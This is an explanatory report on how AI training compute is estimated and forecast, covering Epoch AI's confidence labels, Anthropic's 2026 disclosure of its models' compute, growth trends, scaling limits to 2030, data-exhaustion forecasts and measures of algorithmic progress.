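Researchers who study how benchmark scores depend on compute must leave out compute estimates derived from those scores. GPT-4o's compute, for example, was estimated from a curve relating score to compute, so on a plot of the two it will land near the curve however much compute its training really used. Enough such points would make compute look like an excellent predictor of performance. They would also hide algorithmic progress, since a model that reached its score with a third of the usual compute would appear in the data with the usual amount. Epoch AI therefore records the estimation method for each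 entry, and users can filter out the entries based on benchmark scores.

### How sure Epoch AI is

Each record carries one of three confidence labels. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. If the intervals are accurate, the true value should lie outside them for about one record in ten.

| Label | True value within a factor of | What earns the label |
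|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figures, or the only assumption is a minor one, such as utilization |
| Likely | 10 | A more serious ambiguity, such as MedBERT's unknown number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Key facts such as training time and hardware are themselves estimates |

The bands are very wide by the standards of most statistics. An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP with the middle label covers everything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Each label's error factor is half an order of magnitude larger than the previous one, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rounds the last factor to 30. According to the same page, its charts mark Speculative entries with a small question mark so that readers do not take them as precise. Some of those entries rely on leaks, and others on a developer's remark that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

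The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, so Epoch AI estimated the hardware and duration from secondhand reports. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the widest band therefore runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI is not quite consistent, because its list of large models uses different labels and classes the GPT-4 estimate as "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

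The label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is the most uncertain, so a model with a well-documented training run can carry a poor label because its number of parameters is a guess. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database hosted by another site, also lists separate fields for the lower and upper bounds on training compute and for notes on how staff arrived at the estimate.

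The uncertainty matters in practice because the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models it thought were above this threshold and another 22 it could not confidently place below it.

An individual can do the arithmetic in all of these methods. For example, anyone with the ImageGPT announcement and a V100 data sheet can repeat Epoch AI's calculation. Keeping thousands of records current is harder for one person. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. Readers can report mistakes, but for closed models they rarely have the facts to do so, and the developers who have those facts seldom offer corrections.

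### The disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to an article in which his counterpart at OpenAI had published the equivalent curve for that company. Kaplan (2026) also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) opened with the FLOP figure.

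Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs included some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. He acknowledged that laboratories normally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them had a downside, but he thought the subject had become too important to stay silent.

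These statements are hard to check against Epoch AI's own estimates because the two hardly overlap. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP dates from mid-2025 and has no entries for the 2026 models. Its newest Claude entries are Claude Sonnet 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because the list predates the disclosure, it cannot show whether Epoch AI revised any estimates afterward. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a study of the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

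The older entries are still informative. Epoch AI estimated that Sonnet 4 was below 10²⁶ FLOP and Opus 4 above it. But it thought the true figure for Opus 4 probably lay between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so a value under 10²⁶ would not be surprising. Assuming that Opus 4's successors followed the general trend would cause a larger error. At 4.4 times a year, the growth rate Epoch AI measured for notable models, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 6.6 × 10²⁶ a year later, more than six times Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models. This comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic also releases models smaller than Opus.

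Epoch AI's figure for Opus 4 shows how an error in one estimate can affect others. Epoch AI started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had taken between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assumed that Sonnet 4 was a scaled-up version, and gave Opus 4 a still higher figure because it was a larger model. The recorded figure for 3.5 Sonnet came from benchmark scores. If Anthropic trained more efficiently than the developers of the reference models, as McCandlish believes, that figure was too high and could have raised the later ones. Epoch AI could partly check the 3.5 Sonnet figure against a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is roughly what a run of this size would cost.

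### How one outside estimate changed

At least one independent analyst revised his figures within a day or so. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He explained the revision in a reply to another user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. His original estimate amounted to about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. By the counting formula, that is

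6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (120 × 6.5 × 10¹¹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

He now suggested that the model might have 450 billion active parameters and have been trained on 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much. The number of tokens is calculated from the number of parameters, so an error in the parameter count has a squared effect on the compute estimate.

Nesov also changed his assumptions about number format and utilization, both of which had caused trouble with ImageGPT. He had assumed that Anthropic trained in FP8, an 8-bit format, but now thought a 16-bit format more likely. Older chips run about twice as fast in FP8, so wrongly assuming it roughly doubles the estimate. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the difference is 4.4-fold, by Nesov's figures. He had inferred the model's size partly from the profit Anthropic makes when customers use it, and in that calculation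 he lowered the assumed utilization from 60–70% to about 40%. His new numbers are also guesses, and he chose them to agree with Anthropic's statement, so they are not evidence for it.

He also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, estimates that Mythos was plausibly large enough to use 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. The disclosure is consistent with this estimate.

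Anthropic's spending would have been a poor guide to the compute used to train one of its models, and an outsider who assumed that training runs grow in step with the budget would have been badly wrong. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI has said that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP should cost hundreds of millions at most, or a few percent of that quarter's bill. The rest goes on things such as serving customers and running experiments.

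### What the figure includes

According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, the later stages in which a model is trained to do things like reason through problems. This removes the simplest explanation for some of the gap between Anthropic's statement and outside estimates, which is that Anthropic counted only pretraining. Leaving out post-training could have mattered because developers now rely on it much more than they did when the EU drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute at that time.

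A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate the larger (distillation). Nesov thinks Anthropic may have made one of its 2026 Opus models partly by distillation from Mythos. It is a matter of convention whether the smaller model's compute total should include a share of the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI's rule covers pretrained models that a developer uses as components, but the larger model in these cases is not obviously a component. Anthropic did not specify its own rule.

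Outsiders cannot check the figures either. The claim is favorable to Anthropic because it implies that the company gets more out of its chips than its rivals do, and McCandlish admitted that he could not see other developers' data. But he also used the disclosure to argue for tighter rules on his own company. Anthropic had supported a California law that applies from 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 it had recommended lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that wanted only to look efficient had little reason to add that, and the statement is probably accurate in what it does say.

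backslashN saw this as bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because capable models might need less compute than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on where dangerous abilities begin. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. The disagreement depends on Fable's training compute, which Anthropic has not published.

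### One miss and many

An estimate can turn out three or four times too high without being a failure. Nesov gave no formal interval for his estimate of 3 × 10²⁶, but under Epoch AI's rules a figure based on so many guesses would be rated Speculative, which allows for a true value up to 31 times lower. Similarly, a single overestimate for any other closed model is not necessarily a failure unless it is enormous.

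A series of overestimates is different. The error in each estimate has two parts, which add up on a logarithmic scale:

log (estimate ÷ true value) = shared error + individual error

Some of the error in a compute estimate comes from details of one model, such as a misreported training time, and is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. The rest is shared across estimates because it comes from an assumption the analyst makes about many models, such as the number format or the efficiency of a developer's methods.

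Suppose ten models carry the Likely label and all ten estimates prove to be four times too high. Each is within its tenfold band, but if the errors were independent, the chance that all ten would be overestimates is 1 in 1,024. Independent errors would also largely cancel out, so the average error across the ten, on a logarithmic scale, should be smaller than a factor of about two 90% of the time. A fourfold average would point to a shared error. Epoch AI's bands cannot show whether the records are wrong in the same direction, because they describe each record separately. Adding more models does not help if analysts estimate them all with the same assumptions.

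Anthropic's remark that public estimates were typically too high suggests an error of this kind but is not enough to measure it. Kaplan and McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and they did not say which estimates they had in mind or how far off those were. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a minimum error for estimates above it but not for those below it. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ would be four times too high and still fall below the ceiling.

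The shared error would matter less if it were constant. Estimates that are always three times too high raise the trend line without changing its slope. If the overestimates have grown as developers became more secretive and more efficient, the line is also too steep, and analysts would credit compute with some of the progress that came from better algorithms.

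## Fitting growth trends and finding what could stop them

To measure how fast training compute is growing, analysts plot each model's estimated compute against its release date and fit a line through the points. They fit it to the logarithm of compute, because growth by a constant factor each year then appears as a straight line:

log₁₀ (compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that compute gains in a year, and 10^b is the yearly growth factor, g. The doubling time follows from g:

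doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g

For notable models, growth of 4.4 times a year gives 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.643, or 5.6 months.

Overestimates that grow over time would inflate this rate. If analysts' estimates were right at first but three times too high five years later, the analysts would measure growth of five times a year when the true rate was four.

### Three eras

For their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues took 123 models released between 1952 and 2022 and dropped a few with unusually low compute, such as poker programs. They divided the rest into three groups and fitted a line to each.

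| Group | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 1.5 times | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The second began with deep learning, around 2010. The third group starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and contains models from large companies that could use 10 to 100 times as much compute as was usual at the time.

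To get the intervals, the researchers resampled their data at random 1,000 times. Each time, they multiplied each model's compute by a random factor between a half and two and fitted the line again. This treats the errors as independent, so the intervals don't account for any error that the estimates share.

The large-scale group is the weakest part of the paper. The researchers first picked its members by eye, then looked for a statistical cutoff that would reproduce their choice, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. The six-month figure doesn't depend on this grouping. A single line fitted to all the models from 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, or 5.7 if the fit starts in 2012.

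### Where OpenAI's 3.4 months came from

Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI had published a much shorter doubling time in 2018. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier analysis's small sample and its use of one trend line for what they saw as two groups, regular-scale and large-scale models. A line that runs from the first group to the second includes the jump between them as well as the growth within each.

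A rough calculation shows the jump is about the right size. Six years at 5.7 months per doubling is 12.6 doublings. The large-scale models started two to three orders of magnitude above the others, which adds another 6.6 to 10 doublings. That makes 19 to 23 doublings in 72 months, or one every 3.2 to 3.7 months.

Lyzhov's much slower trend has the same cause. He started from AlphaGo Zero in 2017, at the top of the large-scale group, and GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute three years later.

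The choice greatly affects extrapolations. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 200,000 times, while 5.7 months means about 1,500 times. Sevilla and colleagues cite a study by Lohn and Musser that projected training costs from the 3.4-month figure and concluded that growth could not continue at that rate.

Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting a trend only to models that set a compute record, even though forecasters care most about the largest models, because a few outliers can determine the result. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that they kept later models from counting as records. Excluding them raises the number of record-setting models after 2016 from seven to nine and gives a doubling time of 7.5 months. Including them gives a doubling time of 8.5 months in the paper's table and a year in its text.

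### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Compute for the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. The figure of 4.4-fold a year covers a broader group of models and goes back to 2010, so the two rates don't conflict.

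The five-fold growth agrees with Epoch AI's figures for money and hardware. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance every year. The product of these rates is 5.2. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending, which can stop rising much more suddenly than chips can stop improving.

The second digit of such a rate is not very reliable. In early 2025 Epoch AI compared compute growth in language models developed in China and elsewhere, and reported results from several methods for the 60 models from outside China. Its preferred fit, a single line since 2018, gave growth of 4.8 times a year. Allowing the slope to change once, with shorter segments on either side, gave 4.4 after late 2019. Choosing the fit by a different statistical rule gave 4.3, and using only the largest model at each date, instead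 of the top ten, gave 4.2. Over five years, a rate of 4.8 predicts about twice as much compute as a rate of 4.2.

The preferred fit showed the Chinese models growing by a factor of 2.9 a year, and the alternative rule gave a factor of 3.5. The faster rate shortened the time they would need to reach the other models' level from two years to a year and a half.

### Counting chips instead of training runs

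As laboratories stopped publishing how they trained their models, the points on these charts became less certain. Epoch AI turned increasingly to the supply of computing power, which can be estimated partly from company accounts and activity on building sites. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. In October 2026 Epoch AI added customs records, which it uses to estimate each country's share of chip imports.

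Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the global total in January 2026 was more than 15 million, and the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

On October 29, 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown but could not distinguish them from chance. These signs may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by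 the end of its July quarter.

This rate describes new capacity. When sales grow by a steady factor, the total stock eventually grows by the same factor. Epoch AI's estimate for growth in total capacity is close to this rate, at 2.6 times in a year.

Training compute for frontier models has therefore been growing about twice as fast each year as the supply of chips. Developers can sustain this for a while by training for longer, using number formats that chips process faster, or taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. But if the largest training run's share of the world's chips doubles every year, a share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years. Unless the chip supply grows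 faster, growth in training compute has to slow before then.

The capacity of the largest AI data center has grown faster than total sales. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 by May 2026, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months. By November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months from November 2026. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so work on any larger site due by January 2028 has probably begun, and the record would keep its old pace only if Epoch AI had missed such a site.

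Measuring chip supply has its own weakness, because it's hard to tell who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not report how it divides its chips between its own laboratory, cloud customers and other AI products.

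Knowing a data center's capacity is also not enough to work out the size of a training run. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of that amount.

### Four limits on scaling to 2030

In mid-2024 Epoch AI thought that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 3.1-405B to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published that August, considers whether power, chips, data and latency would allow runs of that size.

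| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer and batch | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

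Epoch AI first estimated how much power a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Meta trained Llama on 16,000 H100 chips, which drew 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed for a run of a given size by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

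Epoch AI then estimated the supply of power. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet services would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. No single site was likely to have that much, so the company would have to link several. Epoch AI judged that fiber-optic connections could carry the traffic between them.

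Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip manufacturing, the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory and the production of high-bandwidth memory. From manufacturers' plans for both, it projected that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. After accounting for chips that would go to competing laboratories or be used to serve customers, it reached a middle estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million.

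The data estimate starts from the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach. That was over 30 times the largest known training dataset. A developer who uses 30 times the data should also make the model about 30 times larger, so compute rises 900-fold, to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence on it was mixed.

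Latency, the unavoidable delay in each step, sets a limit that more chips cannot remove. A model has to finish training on one batch of data before starting the next, and within a batch, the layers of the network have to run in order. Epoch AI estimated the delay at 13.7 microseconds for each matrix multiplication on chips in the same server. Each layer needs four of these and the data passes through it twice, so each batch takes at least about 110 microseconds per layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, and eventually the delays alone add up to more than nine months, the longest training run Epoch AI considered. Slower links between servers lower the model size at which this happens, while larger batches raise it.

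Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and enough for the trend to continue for the rest of the decade. Power would become a constraint first, then chips. Epoch AI did not try to predict whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

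Three months later, Epoch AI published a less optimistic analysis of the engineering. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that data movement starts to limit scaling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, and that developers might reach that point in about three years. Much larger batches could overcome the problem. The first study had also assumed that batches could grow, so the disagreement is partly about how much they can grow.

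By 2026 some of the study's inputs already looked cautious. Epoch AI had assumed that power companies would build no more than they and independent analysts forecast. It estimated that the AI company with the largest power supply would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI may be too hopeful about its own growth, but even if it reaches that capacity a year late, it will beat the 2024 estimate.

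The study was right about chip manufacturing. Venkat Somala reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves.

Financing has become a more pressing concern. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then need to borrow, draw on savings or raise capital to keep building at that rate. But an August case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading laboratories.

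### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text, probably before 2026. This is Epoch AI's best-known forecast of a limit to growth, and the clearest case of Epoch revising a forecast.

They compared how fast training datasets and the supply of available text were growing. The largest language dataset in October 2022 contained about 2 × 10¹² words, and the largest datasets had been doubling in size every 15.8 months. They based a second projection on the finding that the best dataset size rises with the square root of compute.

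They estimated the supply of high-quality text separately from the rest. They found that developers had built three well-known datasets mainly from books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They then estimated how much text existed in digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset. The total came to 9 × 10¹² words, growing by 4% or 5% a year.

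The stock was thus 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset. The largest dataset would grow to that size in about 2.2 doublings, or just under three years, reaching it in the second half of 2025. Lower-quality text, such as most social media posts, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised the paper and replaced the two categories with a single stock, the text of the indexed web. They reduced their estimate of the stock to allow for poor-quality text and increased it because developers can train on the same text more than once. The resulting estimate was the equivalent of about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

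They projected demand by averaging the historical trend with a forecast based on compute. For the second, they assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that gets the most out of a given amount of compute. Since training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the number of tokens, D, depends on compute, C, as follows:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the entire stock. The median projection was that a model would use all of it in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more data than this formula prescribes, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, a training run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all the text, about a year earlier.

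The date moved because the researchers had underestimated the supply. If anything, they had underestimated demand too. By 2024 Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words at about three-quarters of a word per token, which is more than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text. Meta could do this because there was usable text outside the sources that the 2022 paper had counted. The researchers had mentioned that developers might get better at extracting good text from poor sources, and had admitted that they knew little about how quality affects training.

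Measured in tokens, the new stock was more than 30 times the old one. At the 2022 growth rate, that increase would have postponed the date by more than six years. The date moved by only about three, partly because datasets had grown faster than expected. The size of the stock has surprisingly little effect on a forecast of this kind, since each doubling delays the date only a little.

For the same reason, most of the obvious remedies don't help for long. Adding private messages and closed social media platforms would increase the raw total to about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, but it would seriously harm privacy and delay the limit by only a year and a half. Paying ten million people to write full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues were more hopeful about synthetic data, learning from images and other kinds of data, and methods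 that learn more from each word. The 2024 paper predicts that the supply of human-written text will run out, but that developers will probably get around the limit and keep making progress.

The first year of the range is almost over, and the available figures do not suggest that text has run out. By the formula, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter, and both are small parts of the stock. The outside guess that Anthropic's Mythos took 10²⁷ FLOP is based on about 144 trillion tokens, roughly a third of the stock, and some of those could be repeated or synthetic. Developers rarely publish the size or makeup of their datasets, so outsiders might not learn that the text had run out until later.

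### How many models will pass a threshold

Growth trends also affect laws that apply above a fixed amount of compute, like the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

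The calculation first projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will be distributed much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it draws the expected number of models for the year from this distribution and counts those above the threshold. Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to make three scenarios.

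| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI checked it by adding up the power that all projected training runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high for the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered the spending in both. It also asked 13 of its staff for forecasts. For two of the inputs, it chose paths that roughly matched the average forecast, so the scenarios partly reflect what its researchers believed in March 2025.

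The counts leave out many models. At the time, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. It also counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1, are one entry, though a regulator might count them separately.

If the compute estimates were all three times too high, the projection would also put every crossing almost nine months too early, assuming compute grows 4.6 times a year. The projection further assumes that extra spending on the largest cluster will lead to larger training runs and that the rest of the field will lag by the usual amount. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models calls the first of these assumptions into question.

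Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached a similar result with a different method. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They projected a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median scenario would have about 120 by then if the count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

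They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan around that steady number more easily, but developers would not know in advance which of their models the rule would cover.

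## Measuring progress in algorithms

A threshold stated in FLOP covers weaker models at first and stronger ones later, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of performance. Forecasters allow for this with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is 1 in a chosen base year. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with base-year methods, and developers can match it some years later with 10²⁴. The factor for the later year is then 10, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 10²⁵.

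Analysts can measure compute in FLOP, but they have no common unit for improvements in algorithms, which include new network designs, better ways of adjusting parameters, cleaner data and better choices of model size. A direct test would be to train a model with the old methods until it matched a new one, but that usually costs too much. Analysts therefore measure how much performance has improved, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labor and capital don't explain. Any error in the compute estimates also affects the share credited to algorithms.

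### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided the residual by holding performance fixed at AlexNet's level. The 44-fold gain that Cotra took from their study depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also depends on the task. In translation, a transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

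Hernandez and Brown used their result to make an early estimate of growth in effective compute. OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying that by the 25-fold improvement in efficiency over the same period gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), both among Epoch AI's founders and staff, returned to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They objected that the measured rate of progress depends on the performance level held fixed. If the target is easy, the old model needs only a little extra compute to reach it, so the new methods look unimportant. The old model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case the new methods get nearly all the credit. They calculated that the choice of target could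 change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results from more than a hundred models rather than retraining them. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. If models with the same compute and data became more accurate from year to year, they attributed the gain to algorithms. They calculated the rate of progress by dividing the effect of a year by the effect of extra compute. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Better algorithms had no clear effect on how much data a model needed.

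They also divided the credit for past improvements. The share that goes to compute depends on whether one adds the extra compute before or after the new methods, so they averaged over every possible order, a technique from game theory known as Shapley values. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 41% of the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L, a later model that used much more compute and data.

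### Language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. The analysis used 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, because the rest lacked a parameter count, dataset size or other necessary detail. They measured performance by each model's loss, which is how badly it predicted the text.

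A standard scaling law has one term for the error caused by having too few parameters, N, and another for the error caused by having too little data, D. Ho and colleagues made both terms shrink over time:

loss = (a ÷ N^α) × e^(−pt) + (b ÷ D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. A year of progress lowers the first term as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(p/α) would, and the second as much as multiplying the data by e^(q/β) would. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by the product of these two factors. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

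The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

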